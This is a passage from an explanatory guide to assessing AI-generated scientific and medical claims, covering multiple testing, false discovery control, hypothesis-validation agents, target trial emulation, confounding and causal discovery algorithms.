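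Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had made the discovery first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him saying that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but hadn't published. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the shared research to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system and had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. Recul reports that Mestre has since said he can't show that Anthropic took his work, and that he thinks it more likely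 that existing knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the company implied. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the finding drew on his team's work.

A literature search can show only that a claim hasn't been published in the places searched. The log can't rule out that the model had already seen the claim, because it records what the agents retrieved during the run but not what the underlying model learned in training. For example, one of the Kosmos discoveries reproduced a published finding. Kosmos didn't open the paper during its run, but its language model may have encountered the finding earlier.

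For a medical claim, the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the evidence is independent. If the idea about drug D came from an earlier paper that used the same health records, the agent has repeated an old result and added little to it. Finding no earlier paper is only partly reassuring, because drug D and dementia are both common, and other researchers may have looked for a link, found none and published nothing.

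### Why hidden attempts matter

An average Kosmos run includes about 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches. The final report contains three or four stories, each drawing on eight or nine of these tasks, so at most 36 of about 200 tasks contribute to it. Most of the others were probably dull or irrelevant, but someone who reads only the report can't tell whether any of them contradicted the conclusion.

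The count should also include choices made by people. For the protein score, the Kosmos developers generated reports after eight cycles and after 35, preferred the earlier one because its story was more cohesive, and rewrote its titles and summaries by hand before producing the final version. They also say that preliminary runs for three other discoveries gave different results depending on how they had prepared the data.

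An agent that treats significance as a sign of value can produce misleading results without being deceptive, just by keeping the age range, follow-up period or comparison group that gave the lowest p-value. With 20 independent attempts at a relationship that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Attempts on the same data usually overlap, which lowers the figure, but an agent can easily make hundreds. If a developer refuses to release the log, the reviewer should treat the claim as the best result of a large search.

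### What happened with NHANES

Human researchers have already produced a surge of papers by repeating an easy analysis. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a health condition. They found 341 from the previous decade, all of which had passed peer review. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

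Many of the papers used only part of the available data. Fourteen of them studied the same blood measure of inflammation, and ten of those left out survey years they could have included. Two tested whether it was associated with diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. Researchers can have good reasons for leaving years out, such as a change in how the survey measured something, but Suchak and colleagues found that the papers generally didn't justify it. The ten two-year surveys from 1999 to 2018 contain 55 unbroken periods, and each gives researchers another chance to get a low p-value.

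The surge extends well beyond one survey. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, compared publication counts for 36 health and biomedical datasets with forecasts from the trend up to 2022. Nine datasets exceeded the forecast range in 2025, with a combined 23,005 papers, about three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than the trend predicted. The number of papers mentioning genomics, used as a comparison, grew only 1.4-fold. Some of the growth is presumably legitimate, so the excess isn't a count of bad papers. Both teams infer the role of AI largely from the timing and the formulaic style.

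Papers using Mendelian randomization, a method based on inherited genetic variants, have had a similar boom. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) describes how easy-to-use software can run the analysis and a language model can then draft the paper. Spick and colleagues give figures for FinnGen, a Finnish genetic study that many of these papers use, though they don't count the Mendelian randomization papers separately. Publications using FinnGen rose 5.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, and the share with "causal" in the title rose from 17% to 31%, so the number with "causal" in the title grew roughly tenfold. A literature-based AI system searching for support for a causal claim will now find many of these papers, so when a reviewer checks a citation, it's worth asking whether the cited study was one of a large batch.

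In response, PLOS and Frontiers have stopped considering studies that use NHANES without further experiments or data, according to Ide and Nakayama (2026) in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*. PLOS One's rejection rate for these papers has risen from 40% to 94%. Ide and Nakayama think 94% seems high and worry that strict rules will also discourage honest exploratory work.

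The Journal of Global Health relies on disclosure instead. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires authors to list their similar papers from the past three years and any earlier studies of the same question in the same data. They must also explain what is original, how they dealt with multiple testing, and how they used AI chatbots. A reviewer could ask the same questions of anyone who submits an AI-generated claim. The rules depend on honest answers, though, and a log that records each test as it runs is harder to falsify. Byrne and Stender also recommend preregistration, where researchers file their plan before they see the results. An agent can do this with almost no effort by writing its plan to a time-stamped file before it can access the outcomes.

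### Controlling false discoveries

Once the reviewer knows how many tests the agent ran, correcting for them is easy. The simplest method, Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00005, and drug D's p-value of 0.0009 is much too large. Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive across all the tests. This is stricter than a reviewer needs when choosing leads for further study, because a few false leads are tolerable there.

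False discovery control instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. In Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's version, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. The result estimates the false discovery rate if the analyst accepts that finding and every finding with a smaller p-value. On the earlier assumptions, about seven of the 1,000 pairs should have a p-value as low as drug D's, about one of them by chance (1,000 × 0.0009 = 0.9). The estimated false discovery rate is therefore 0.9 ÷ 7, or about 13%.

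The 13% is an average over the seven. Drug D has the largest p-value among them, so it is the most likely to be a fluke, with a probability nearer 30% if all the real effects are equally easy to detect. That is still far below the 75% for the full batch of 65. If the agent had submitted only these seven, the reviewer would have avoided 48 of the 49 false leads but missed ten of the 16 real effects.

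All of this depends on how many analyses the agent ran. If the log shows that it analyzed every pair in ten ways and kept the lowest p-value each time, chance could produce up to nine results as strong as drug D's. Finding seven would then not be evidence that any of them is real.

If the log is complete and shows one analysis per pair, chance is a fairly minor worry for drug D, and systematic error is a bigger worry. The correction, like Jager and Leek's method, counts an association caused by confounding as a genuine discovery.

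The NHANES papers on depression show the same thing with real data. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked a different factor or measure to depression with a p-value below 0.05, none of which had corrected for false discoveries. When they applied Benjamini–Yekutieli, a stricter version of the method that works even when the tests are related, only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant.

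That number depends heavily on the method. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg version would have kept all 28 if these were the only tests, because even the largest p-value, 0.044, is below 0.05. The stricter version multiplies every p-value by a further 3.9, which has the same effect as assuming researchers ran 110 tests and left 82 unpublished. They may well have run more, since the latest NHANES survey includes more than 700 variables. But even with 700 tests, the ordinary method would still keep 12 of the 28, including the links with poor dental health and physical activity, so chance is a poor explanation for these. However, a survey that measures everything at one time can't show whether bad teeth make people depressed or depressed people stop going to the dentist.

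### Comparing a claim with random ones

When nobody knows how many tests a system ran, an auditor can estimate how often an arbitrary claim of the same form would have done as well. Nusrat and Nusrat did this in *When AI Does Science* (2025) for three hypotheses Kosmos generated about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and repeated it with thousands of randomly chosen genes.

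In one hypothesis about breast cancer cells, Kosmos proposed that the activity of the gene CDO1 before radiation predicts how strongly a group of other genes switches on afterwards. Across 16 cell lines the correlation was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes correlated as strongly. The same hypothesis proposed that a second gene, OGT, predicts how strongly another group switches off. Its correlation was 0.23, which 34% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as the audit's one well-supported discovery.

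They judged another hypothesis uncertain. Kosmos had proposed that a score from 12 genes predicts which prostate cancer patients will relapse after radiotherapy. In 248 patients, those with higher scores did relapse more, with a hazard ratio of 2.46 and a p-value of 0.007. The score ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random 12-gene scores, but 37% of the random scores had a hazard ratio at least as extreme. The activity of many genes varies together with how fast a tumour grows, so even a random handful can predict relapse, and the p-value doesn't show whether the chosen genes predict it better than random ones.

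The remaining hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Kosmos had predicted a positive correlation, but the correlation was −0.40, and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong, whether positive or negative. Nusrat and Nusrat call this hypothesis refuted.

The audit is a useful model, but its verdicts are less secure than they look. The test that supposedly refuted the hypothesis used only four cell lines. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of those give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so even a perfect result would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The test could hardly have supported the hypothesis even if it were true, so "unsupported" would be a fairer verdict.

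The success has the opposite problem. If 0.39% of 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1, then 39 genes did. CDO1's result would be impressive if Kosmos had picked the gene in advance, but unremarkable if it had scanned thousands of genes and reported one of the best. The audit compares CDO1 with random genes, but the fair comparison might be with the best gene from a search, so the reviewer again needs the log to see how many genes Kosmos scanned. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and could confirm associations but not causes. Three hypotheses are also far too few to estimate a success rate.

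### Testing a claim's implications one at a time

A system can control its error rate as it searches, instead of reconstructing the search afterwards. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, POPPER. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories rather than confirm them.

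POPPER starts with a hypothesis such as "gene A regulates B" and a description of the available datasets. A language model that has access to the column names but not the data proposes a sub-hypothesis, a measurable implication that should hold if the main hypothesis is true. Another model scores the sub-hypothesis for relevance, and POPPER discards proposals that score too low. An agent then writes and runs the code for a statistical test and reports a p-value. POPPER converts this into a betting e-value, multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds, and stops when the product is large enough or it runs out of tests.

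The betting e-value works like the payout on a fair bet against the null hypothesis, which here is that A does not regulate B. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes everything in each round. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1, whatever the next bet is and whenever the gambler decides to stop. The chance of ever reaching 10 units is then at most one in ten. For a 10% error rate, POPPER therefore accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10. (The confounding E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be, is unrelated.)

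The conversion formula is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = ½, this is e = 1 ÷ (2√p). A p-value of 1 halves the gambler's wealth, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 0.0025 multiplies it by ten. The bet is fair because the average payout is exactly 1 when p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. POPPER first looked for physical interactions between the relevant proteins and got a p-value of 1, so the total fell to 0.5. Next it checked whether ZAP70's activity rises and falls with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues, and a p-value of 0.0088 brought the total to 2.67. The third test failed to run. In the fourth, POPPER checked whether people with rare variants of ZAP70 differ in related immune traits, and a p-value of 0.00047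 took the total to 30.78. That figure fits only if POPPER also halved the total for the failed test. Because the total was above 10, POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

To measure the error rate, Huang and colleagues made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship. They used a set of published findings from several fields and two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune signal. The table gives the share of false hypotheses that each version accepted, against a target of 10%. Fisher's method is a traditional way to pool p-values.

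| Version | Published findings | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| With Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

The full version accepted 64%, 58% and 59% of the true hypotheses. The results also depended on the language model. With a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who did the same task had error rates and power similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. With nine people, though, the study could have detected only a large difference.

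With about 58% power and an 8% error rate, POPPER is about seven times as likely to accept a true hypothesis as a false one. If one claim in 50 were true, about one in eight accepted claims would be true, which makes POPPER a useful filter but still leaves the reviewer a lot of work.

The mathematical guarantee needs three assumptions. The decision to stop may depend only on results already seen, which is easy to arrange. The choice of each test must not depend on the data that test will use, which is why the design model is given only column names. Huang and colleagues also require the models' training to be independent of the data, which is hard to ensure with famous public datasets because papers in the training data may already reveal which tests will succeed. Drug D's p-value would give a betting e-value of 16.7, enough for POPPER to accept the claim immediately. But this p-value can't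 count, because the agent chose drug D after seeing its result. POPPER would have to start again with tests on fresh data.

The remaining assumption, that every sub-hypothesis is false if the main hypothesis is false, is the hardest to satisfy for a causal claim. The tissue test for ZAP70 probably violates it. T cells, a type of immune cell, make both ZAP70 and interleukin-2, so tissues with more T cells will have more of each even if neither affects the other. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests by hand and judged that 77% followed strongly from the main hypothesis, while POPPER's own relevance check passed 85%.

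The measured error rates don't measure how much harm this does, because the experiments created false hypotheses by shuffling the data, which removes every association, including those due to confounding. The false claims that most worry a medical reviewer come with a strong association. If drug D does nothing for the brain but doctors give it to healthier patients, its users will have less dementia in one database after another. POPPER could multiply those results into an enormous e-value even though the claim is false.

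## Comparing the analysis with the trial it stands in for

An association can persist after a rerun and a correction for multiple tests and still come from the way the agent set up the comparison. To check for this, the reviewer describes the randomized trial that would answer the question about drug D, in enough detail that somebody could run it, and then looks for every place where the agent's analysis differs from that trial. Epidemiologists call the imagined trial the target trial, and an observational study that tries to copy it a target trial emulation.

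Writing out the target trial's protocol helps even if nobody runs the trial, because it forces analysts to make decisions that are easy to leave vague when working with old records, especially about who counts as treated and when follow-up starts. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, separate the biases that analysts create through these decisions from problems already in the data, such as confounding. The target trial protects only against the biases that analysts create, but those are very common. Hansford, Islam and colleagues report that over 75% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies had at least one avoidable bias from a badly chosen starting point. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, give 70% for what appears to be the same sample,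 but either figure is high enough that a reviewer should expect to find such a bias.

### The target trial for drug D

The protocol has seven parts. Suppose the agent's log shows the analysis in the third column.

| Part | Target trial | What the agent did | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | People over 60 with high blood pressure, no dementia, and no use of either study drug in the past year | Took everyone over 60 without dementia | Includes long-term users and people with normal blood pressure |
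| Treatments compared | Start drug D, or start another standard blood pressure drug | Compared people with any prescription for drug D with people who had none | Non-users may have no reason to take the drug |
| Assignment | By chance | Left to doctors and patients; adjusted for age and sex | No adjustment for frailty, blood pressure or schooling |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Day each person entered the records | Counts time before the first prescription as treated |
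| Outcome | Dementia, found at scheduled tests by staff who don't know the treatment | First dementia code in the records | Depends on who visits a doctor |
| Effect of interest | Effect of starting drug D rather than the other drug, whether or not people continue | Difference between users and non-users | Matches no decision that a doctor makes |
| Analysis | One comparison, planned in advance | One of 1,000 comparisons, picked by p-value | No plan on file before the agent saw the outcomes |

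In a real emulation, the analysts must also turn each line of the protocol into a rule that a computer can apply. *Combination finerenone and empagliflozin for chronic kidney disease with type 2 diabetes* has a table of such rules, modelled on a trial called CONFIDENCE. For example, the protocol required patients to be on a stable dose of certain blood pressure drugs, and the analysts checked this by looking for at least two consecutive outpatient prescriptions.

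Reviewers can now routinely ask for such a table. The TARGET statement, published in 2025, is a 21-item checklist for reporting target trial emulations. According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, it requires researchers to specify each part of the trial and explain how they matched it in the data, and encourages them to state the assumptions behind a causal interpretation. Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference* that PLOS Medicine asks new submissions to follow it. But TARGET covers only reporting, so a study can satisfy all 21 items and still be badly confounded. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding.

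### When the clock starts

The start of follow-up may be the most damaging line in drug D's table. Suppose drug D has no effect on dementia, and everyone develops it at a rate of 1 case per 100 person-years. Five thousand people enter the records and get their first prescription for drug D an average of one year later. After that prescription they have 200 cases in 20,000 person-years, which is the expected rate of 1 per 100.

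The agent, however, counts them as users from the day they entered the records. This adds 5,000 person-years to their total but no cases, because a person had to reach the first prescription without dementia to join the group. The rate among users becomes

200 ÷ (20,000 + 5,000) = 0.8 per 100 person-years.

If non-users have a rate of 1 per 100, the hazard ratio is 0.80, the same 20% reduction as with drug D. With 200 cases and a large comparison group, the p-value would be about 0.002.

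Epidemiologists call the added year immortal time, because in studies of survival nobody in the treated group could have died during it. The mistake also pushes the non-users' rate slightly above 1 per 100, because people who developed dementia before they would have started drug D count as non-users. This makes the drug look even better.

Real examples can be worse. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the naive approach gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 (interval 0.49 to 0.64), an apparent 44% reduction that came entirely from the design. When the same researchers imitated the design of an actual trial, they got 1.12 (interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's result.

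For drug D, the agent can make a simple repair by starting follow-up at the first prescription or counting the year before it as untreated time. Some questions need more work because a patient's treatment group isn't clear on the first day. In a study of surgery for lung cancer, patients had up to six months after diagnosis to have the operation, so a patient who died in the second month could have belonged to either group. Analysts usually handle this by copying each patient's record and putting one copy in each group. They stop following a copy once the patient does something its group doesn't allow, such as having surgery when the copy is in the no-surgery group. The copies dropped this way differ from those that remain, so analysts give extra weight to the remaining copies that resemble them.

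A reviewer can spot immortal time in a log by looking for groups defined by something that happened after follow-up began. Phrases such as "ever used", "completed treatment" or "at least two prescriptions" are common signs.

### Who takes the drug, and why

Drug D's users include people who had been taking it for years when they entered the records. The agent's analysis therefore misses anyone the drug harmed early on, the same mistake as in the old hormone therapy studies. A new-user design avoids this by including only people who are just starting the drug. The warning sign is that the analysis doesn't require a look-back period, a stretch of earlier records in which the person had no prescription for the drug.

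New users still need a comparison group. Non-users are a poor choice because they include people with healthy blood pressure, people who never see a doctor, and people too ill for another pill. The alternative is an active comparator, a different drug that doctors prescribe for the same condition. For example, *Enhancing evidence-based care using trial emulation in electronic health records* emulates a placebo-controlled trial of the diabetes drug empagliflozin. Health records contain no placebo group, so the researchers compared people starting empagliflozin with people starting another class of diabetes drug. For drug D, the agent should use another blood pressure drug. But a hazard ratio of 0.80 could then mean either that drug D protects the brain or that the other drug harms it.

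Doctors have reasons even for choosing one blood pressure drug over another. When those reasons also affect the outcome, the comparison suffers from confounding by indication. High blood pressure in middle age raises the risk of dementia, so comparing treated people with untreated ones could make drug D look harmful. But doctors may also avoid drug D in frail patients who might faint and fall, which would make its users healthier than average. If adjusting for recorded differences shifts the estimate a lot, unrecorded differences may matter too. According to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2025), an emulation removes this confounding only if the records include every variable that influenced both the choice of treatment and the prognosis.

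Reverse causation is a particular danger with dementia because the disease begins years before diagnosis. In those years people may lose weight, miss appointments or have lower blood pressure, and each of these makes a new prescription less likely. Early dementia would then reduce the use of drug D, which would make the drug look protective in the records. Restricting the study to new users doesn't help, because people with undiagnosed dementia are less likely to start the drug. A benefit that appears within months of the first prescription suggests reverse causation, since that is too soon for a drug that is supposed to slow a disease over decades. The agent can test for this by ignoring diagnoses in the first few years and checking whether the benefit remains.

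### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Suppose the agent corrects all of this and still gets the same hazard ratio and interval. Unmeasured confounding is then the main remaining worry, and the confounding E-value puts a number on it. It is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the drug and the disease, beyond everything the analysis has already adjusted for, to explain away the result. The formula is

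E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the risk ratio. For a ratio below 1, the reviewer first divides 1 by it. The hazard ratio can stand in for the risk ratio as long as few people develop the disease during the study.

For drug D, 1 ÷ 0.80 is 1.25, and 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) = 1.81. The same calculation for 0.91, the interval's limit nearer to 1, gives 1.43. A confounder would therefore need risk ratios of at least 1.81 with both drug D and dementia to reduce the estimate to no effect, or at least 1.43 with both to bring the interval up to 1.

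The formula comes from a limit on how much a confounder can distort the ratio. If a trait is *a* times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of disease by *b*, it can distort the ratio by a factor of at most *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1). Setting *a* equal to *b* and the distortion to 1.25 gives 1.81. A trait three times as common in one group could also be enough, even if it raised the risk of dementia by only 50%.

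The usual criticism of the E-value is that it doesn't show whether such a confounder exists. It depends only on the estimate, so a hazard ratio of 0.80 gives an E-value of 1.81 whether it comes from a crude comparison of users and non-users or from a careful study with good data on frailty. For drug D, frailty could be such a confounder. If 10% of its users and 30% of the comparison group are frail, and frailty multiplies the risk of dementia by 2.5, a useless drug would show a hazard ratio of 0.79. The E-value also assumes that confounding is the only problem. The useless drug in the immortal-time example also has an E-value of 1.81, although that example contains no confounder.

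The number is more useful when compared with the confounders the analyst measured. Yang and colleagues recommend judging possible unmeasured confounders against these. If recorded traits such as diabetes or past strokes have associations with drug choice or dementia well below 1.81, a hidden trait would need unusually strong associations to reach that number. If several recorded traits are near 1.81, the result is fragile.

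### How often careful emulations match the trials

RCT-DUPLICATE is the best-known attempt to test how well this approach works. Wang and Schneeweiss's *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* reports on 32 drug trials, 30 finished and two still running, that the project imitated with data from three US insurance databases. For each trial, the researchers compared new users of the drugs, matched them on more than 100 characteristics, and registered the protocol before they looked at how treatment related to the outcome. They deliberately chose trials that insurance data could imitate well.

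Across the 32 trials, the correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.91. The database estimate fell within the trial's 95% interval in 66% of cases. Wang and Schneeweiss then divided the trials by how closely they could copy each trial's design with the available data. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 close emulations and 0.53 for the other 16.

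The 0.93 often quoted as the accuracy of a well-designed emulation comes from a split the researchers made after the main analysis. A definition of "close" written at that stage can favour the pairs that agreed, even if nobody intends it. The intervals are also wide, from 0.79 to 0.97 for the close group and from 0.00 to 0.83 for the rest. Removing one or two unusual pairs moved the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. The researchers made two predictions before the trial results came out, so hindsight could not have influenced them, and both agreed with the trials. However, one of those trials had an interval from 0.59 to 2.79, which a wide range of predictions would have agreed with.

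A correlation also doesn't measure how far off a single estimate might be. Wang and Schneeweiss report that 95% of the differences between a trial and its emulation should fall between −0.38 and 0.39 on the logarithmic scale. For an emulation with a hazard ratio of 0.80, that range corresponds to a trial result between about 0.55 and 1.18, although part of the spread is due to chance.

Two of the 32 trials tested blood pressure drugs and are the closest thing to a precedent for drug D. Wang and Schneeweiss classed both as close emulations. For TRANSCEND, the hazard ratio was 0.92 in the trial and 0.88 in the database, and only the database's interval excluded 1. For ONTARGET, which compared two active drugs, the trial found no difference (1.01, interval 0.94 to 1.09), while the database showed a clear benefit (0.83, interval 0.77 to 0.90). The database result was 0.68 before matching, so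 matching on more than 100 characteristics removed only about half the error. The ONTARGET emulation's E-values for confounding are 1.70 for the estimate and 1.46 for the interval limit nearer 1, almost the same as drug D's. Confounding may not explain the whole gap, since the share of women differed by 27 percentage points between the trial and the database. Still, a reviewer who trusted the emulation because of its design and E-value would have wrongly accepted the benefit.

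Three diabetes trials show how a poor comparator can produce the same error. Each found that a newer drug made no difference to cardiovascular events compared with placebo, with hazard ratios between 0.98 and 1.02. The database studies replaced placebo with a much cheaper class of drug, and all three found an apparent benefit, with hazard ratios from 0.81 to 0.90. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected problems with this comparison because people who take expensive drugs tend to be wealthier, and insurance claims record wealth poorly.

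A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement overall. Across 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, the correlation was 0.58. Among the 62 closer emulations, it was 0.83. This supports the idea that closer emulations agree better with trials, though the review isn't a fully independent check because it includes RCT-DUPLICATE.

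*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, an exploratory reanalysis of RCT-DUPLICATE, traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials. Some began treatment in hospital, some made patients stop earlier medicines, and some tested drugs whose effects were slow to appear. In the trials with delayed effects, participants stayed in the analysis for a median of 24 to 36 months. Patients in the databases stopped their drugs sooner, so their median was only 4 to 18 months. This is a problem for drug D, because a drug that prevents dementia would probably need much longer to show an effect.

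These studies also cover emulations that experts designed one at a time, for questions promising enough to justify a trial. The agent's comparison of users with non-users is not such an emulation, so neither 0.93 nor 0.82 applies to it.

### Agents that build emulations

An agent could apply a proper target trial protocol to all 1,000 pairs as easily as it could run a crude comparison. Several systems now automate parts of this work, and the reviewer has to find out which parts their developers tested.

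VirtualTrialHarness, from the Mayo Clinic, builds patient groups from hospital records by following a protocol that somebody else has written. This is difficult because the clinic's data dictionary lists more than 150 tables for the core records alone, and a program can easily confuse a drug that a doctor ordered with one that a nurse gave. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 24 protocols, each run twice in each of three complicated synthetic databases. After one clarification of the protocol, all five required outputs matched the reference answers in 137 of 144 runs, or 95.1%. When the same language model had to search the same written guidance itself, instead of being given the relevant part at each step, it succeeded in 60.4% of runs.

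The team also ran adapted versions of two other systems on its largest database, 48 times each:

| System | Program ran | All outputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualTrialHarness | 46 | 44 |
| HealthFlow, adapted | 41 | 1 |
| EmulatRx, adapted | 23 | 0 |

Twenty of the 23 EmulatRx programs that ran returned an empty patient group, which shows that a program can run without an error message and still produce an unusable result. The table isn't a fair ranking, because VirtualTrialHarness's developers designed the benchmark and adapted their rivals' systems.

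"Correct" in this table means that the system found the right patients and dates for the protocol it received. The benchmark didn't score estimates of treatment effects. If the protocol had compared users of drug D with non-users from the day they entered the records, a system could have earned full marks for building that comparison.

A related tool, THESEUS, translates a written study design into settings for standard analysis software. *From study design to executable code* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on published studies and found overall accuracies from 82% to 97%. The models did worst on the follow-up window. For studies from outside the software's research community, two of the smaller models got the window right only 53% of the time. A reviewer with time to check only one setting should therefore choose the window, where a mistake can change the result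 without causing an error message.

*ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) goes further and writes the final report. It first records what the data can support, such as which fields contain dates and which are only stand-ins for an outcome. It then blocks any claim that it can't trace to a result, a piece of code or a stated assumption. Fan and colleagues tested it on 36 tasks, all using one set of records from 1,295 liver cancer patients. The code ran in 92% of tasks, and 90% of the factual claims were traceable. When they turned off the block on untraceable claims, the code still ran in 92% of tasks, but the share of unsupported claims rose from 6% to 26%. They say that a successful run doesn't establish causal validity or adequate control of confounding.

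*TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest scope and describes five agents. One supervises, and the others retrieve earlier trials, build the dataset, give clinical advice and run the statistics. The statistical agent chooses between matching, weighting and no adjustment, and the system can revise the protocol repeatedly until the result is "satisfactory". It can also measure how each eligibility rule affects the estimated treatment effect and use this to choose better rules. Choosing rules this way is reasonable for planning a real trial, because the trial will then test the choice. But if someone cites the emulated result itself as evidence, that result has the same problem as the result of any search that keeps the best of many attempts.

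The same group has since published EmulatRx, which also has five agents with these roles. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* reports that EmulatRx reproduced "many" known treatment effects from past trials. Reproducing known effects is a more relevant test than whether the code runs, but the announcement doesn't give the number of trials attempted, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Fei Wang, who led the work, says randomized trials are still necessary.

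The developers of VirtualTrialHarness and ProCARE distinguished working code from valid inference, but a reader who sees "95.1%" beside the words "virtual trial" could easily confuse the two. The dispute over TRIALSCOPE, an AI system that emulates trials from medical records, was about validity. Its developers wrote that evidence of a drug's efficacy need not be limited to cases where a randomized trial exists. According to RAPS, Issa Dahabreh of Harvard and colleagues replied in an accompanying editorial that the simulations hadn't done enough to address unmeasured confounding. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Copilots to Generate Causal Evidence*, Petersen, Alaa and colleagues likewise consider current AI-driven analysis of health data ill-equipped to handle the many threats to causal validity. They would rather have AI help researchers state their assumptions and test their analysis plans.

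Yang and colleagues offer a rule for how much weight to give an emulation. Where a trial is feasible and ethical, an emulation can be supportive evidence at best, and only if the researchers fixed its key assumption in advance and had some way to probe it. Otherwise it is exploratory, as the agent's finding about drug D is. The agent could raise the finding to supportive by first filing the corrected protocol, with a plan for probing unmeasured confounding, and then running a new emulation on records it hasn't yet analyzed.

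## Checking causal graphs inferred by algorithm

A target trial emulation depends on a judgment about which variables to adjust for. An agent can leave that decision to a causal discovery algorithm, which takes a table of health records and returns a causal graph, a loop-free diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. The agent may then use the graph to choose its adjustments, or submit an arrow from drug D to dementia as evidence that the drug causes dementia. Either way, the reviewer needs to know what the algorithm assumed. One common assumption can fail without any sign in the data, and ordinary medical care can easily make it fail.

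### How the PC algorithm draws a graph

The best-known method is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works from the pattern of independence in the data, meaning which variables carry no information about which others. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, describe the steps:

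1. Draw a link between every pair of variables.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other variables that makes the two independent when the analyst holds that set fixed. If such a set exists, delete the link. The set can be empty, which means that the two variables are independent to begin with.
3. Find every trio in which A and C each have a link to B but not to each other. If B was not in the set that separated A from C, point both arrows at B.
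4. Add an arrowhead to any other link where the opposite direction would create a loop, or a meeting of arrows that step 3 ruled out.

Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Its users have fewer strokes, but among people with the same blood pressure, drug use and strokes are independent. The PC algorithm therefore deletes the link between the drug and strokes and keeps the links between each of them and blood pressure.

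Step 3 relies on a different pattern, in which two independent causes become associated when an analyst looks only at people with the same value of their shared effect. For example, flu and hay fever both cause sneezing and are otherwise unrelated. Among people who are sneezing, those without flu are more likely to have hay fever, since something must be making them sneeze. Researchers call the shared effect a collider because the arrows from the two causes collide there. When three variables are joined by only two links, no other arrangement produces this pattern, so PC can add arrowheads pointing to the collider.

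The blood pressure data fit three graphs: a chain from drug to blood pressure to stroke, the same chain reversed, and a graph in which blood pressure causes both drug use and stroke. The PC algorithm leaves such links without arrowheads, so its output usually represents a class of graphs that fit the data equally well. A reviewer who sees a diagram with an arrowhead on every link should ask where the extra arrowheads came from.

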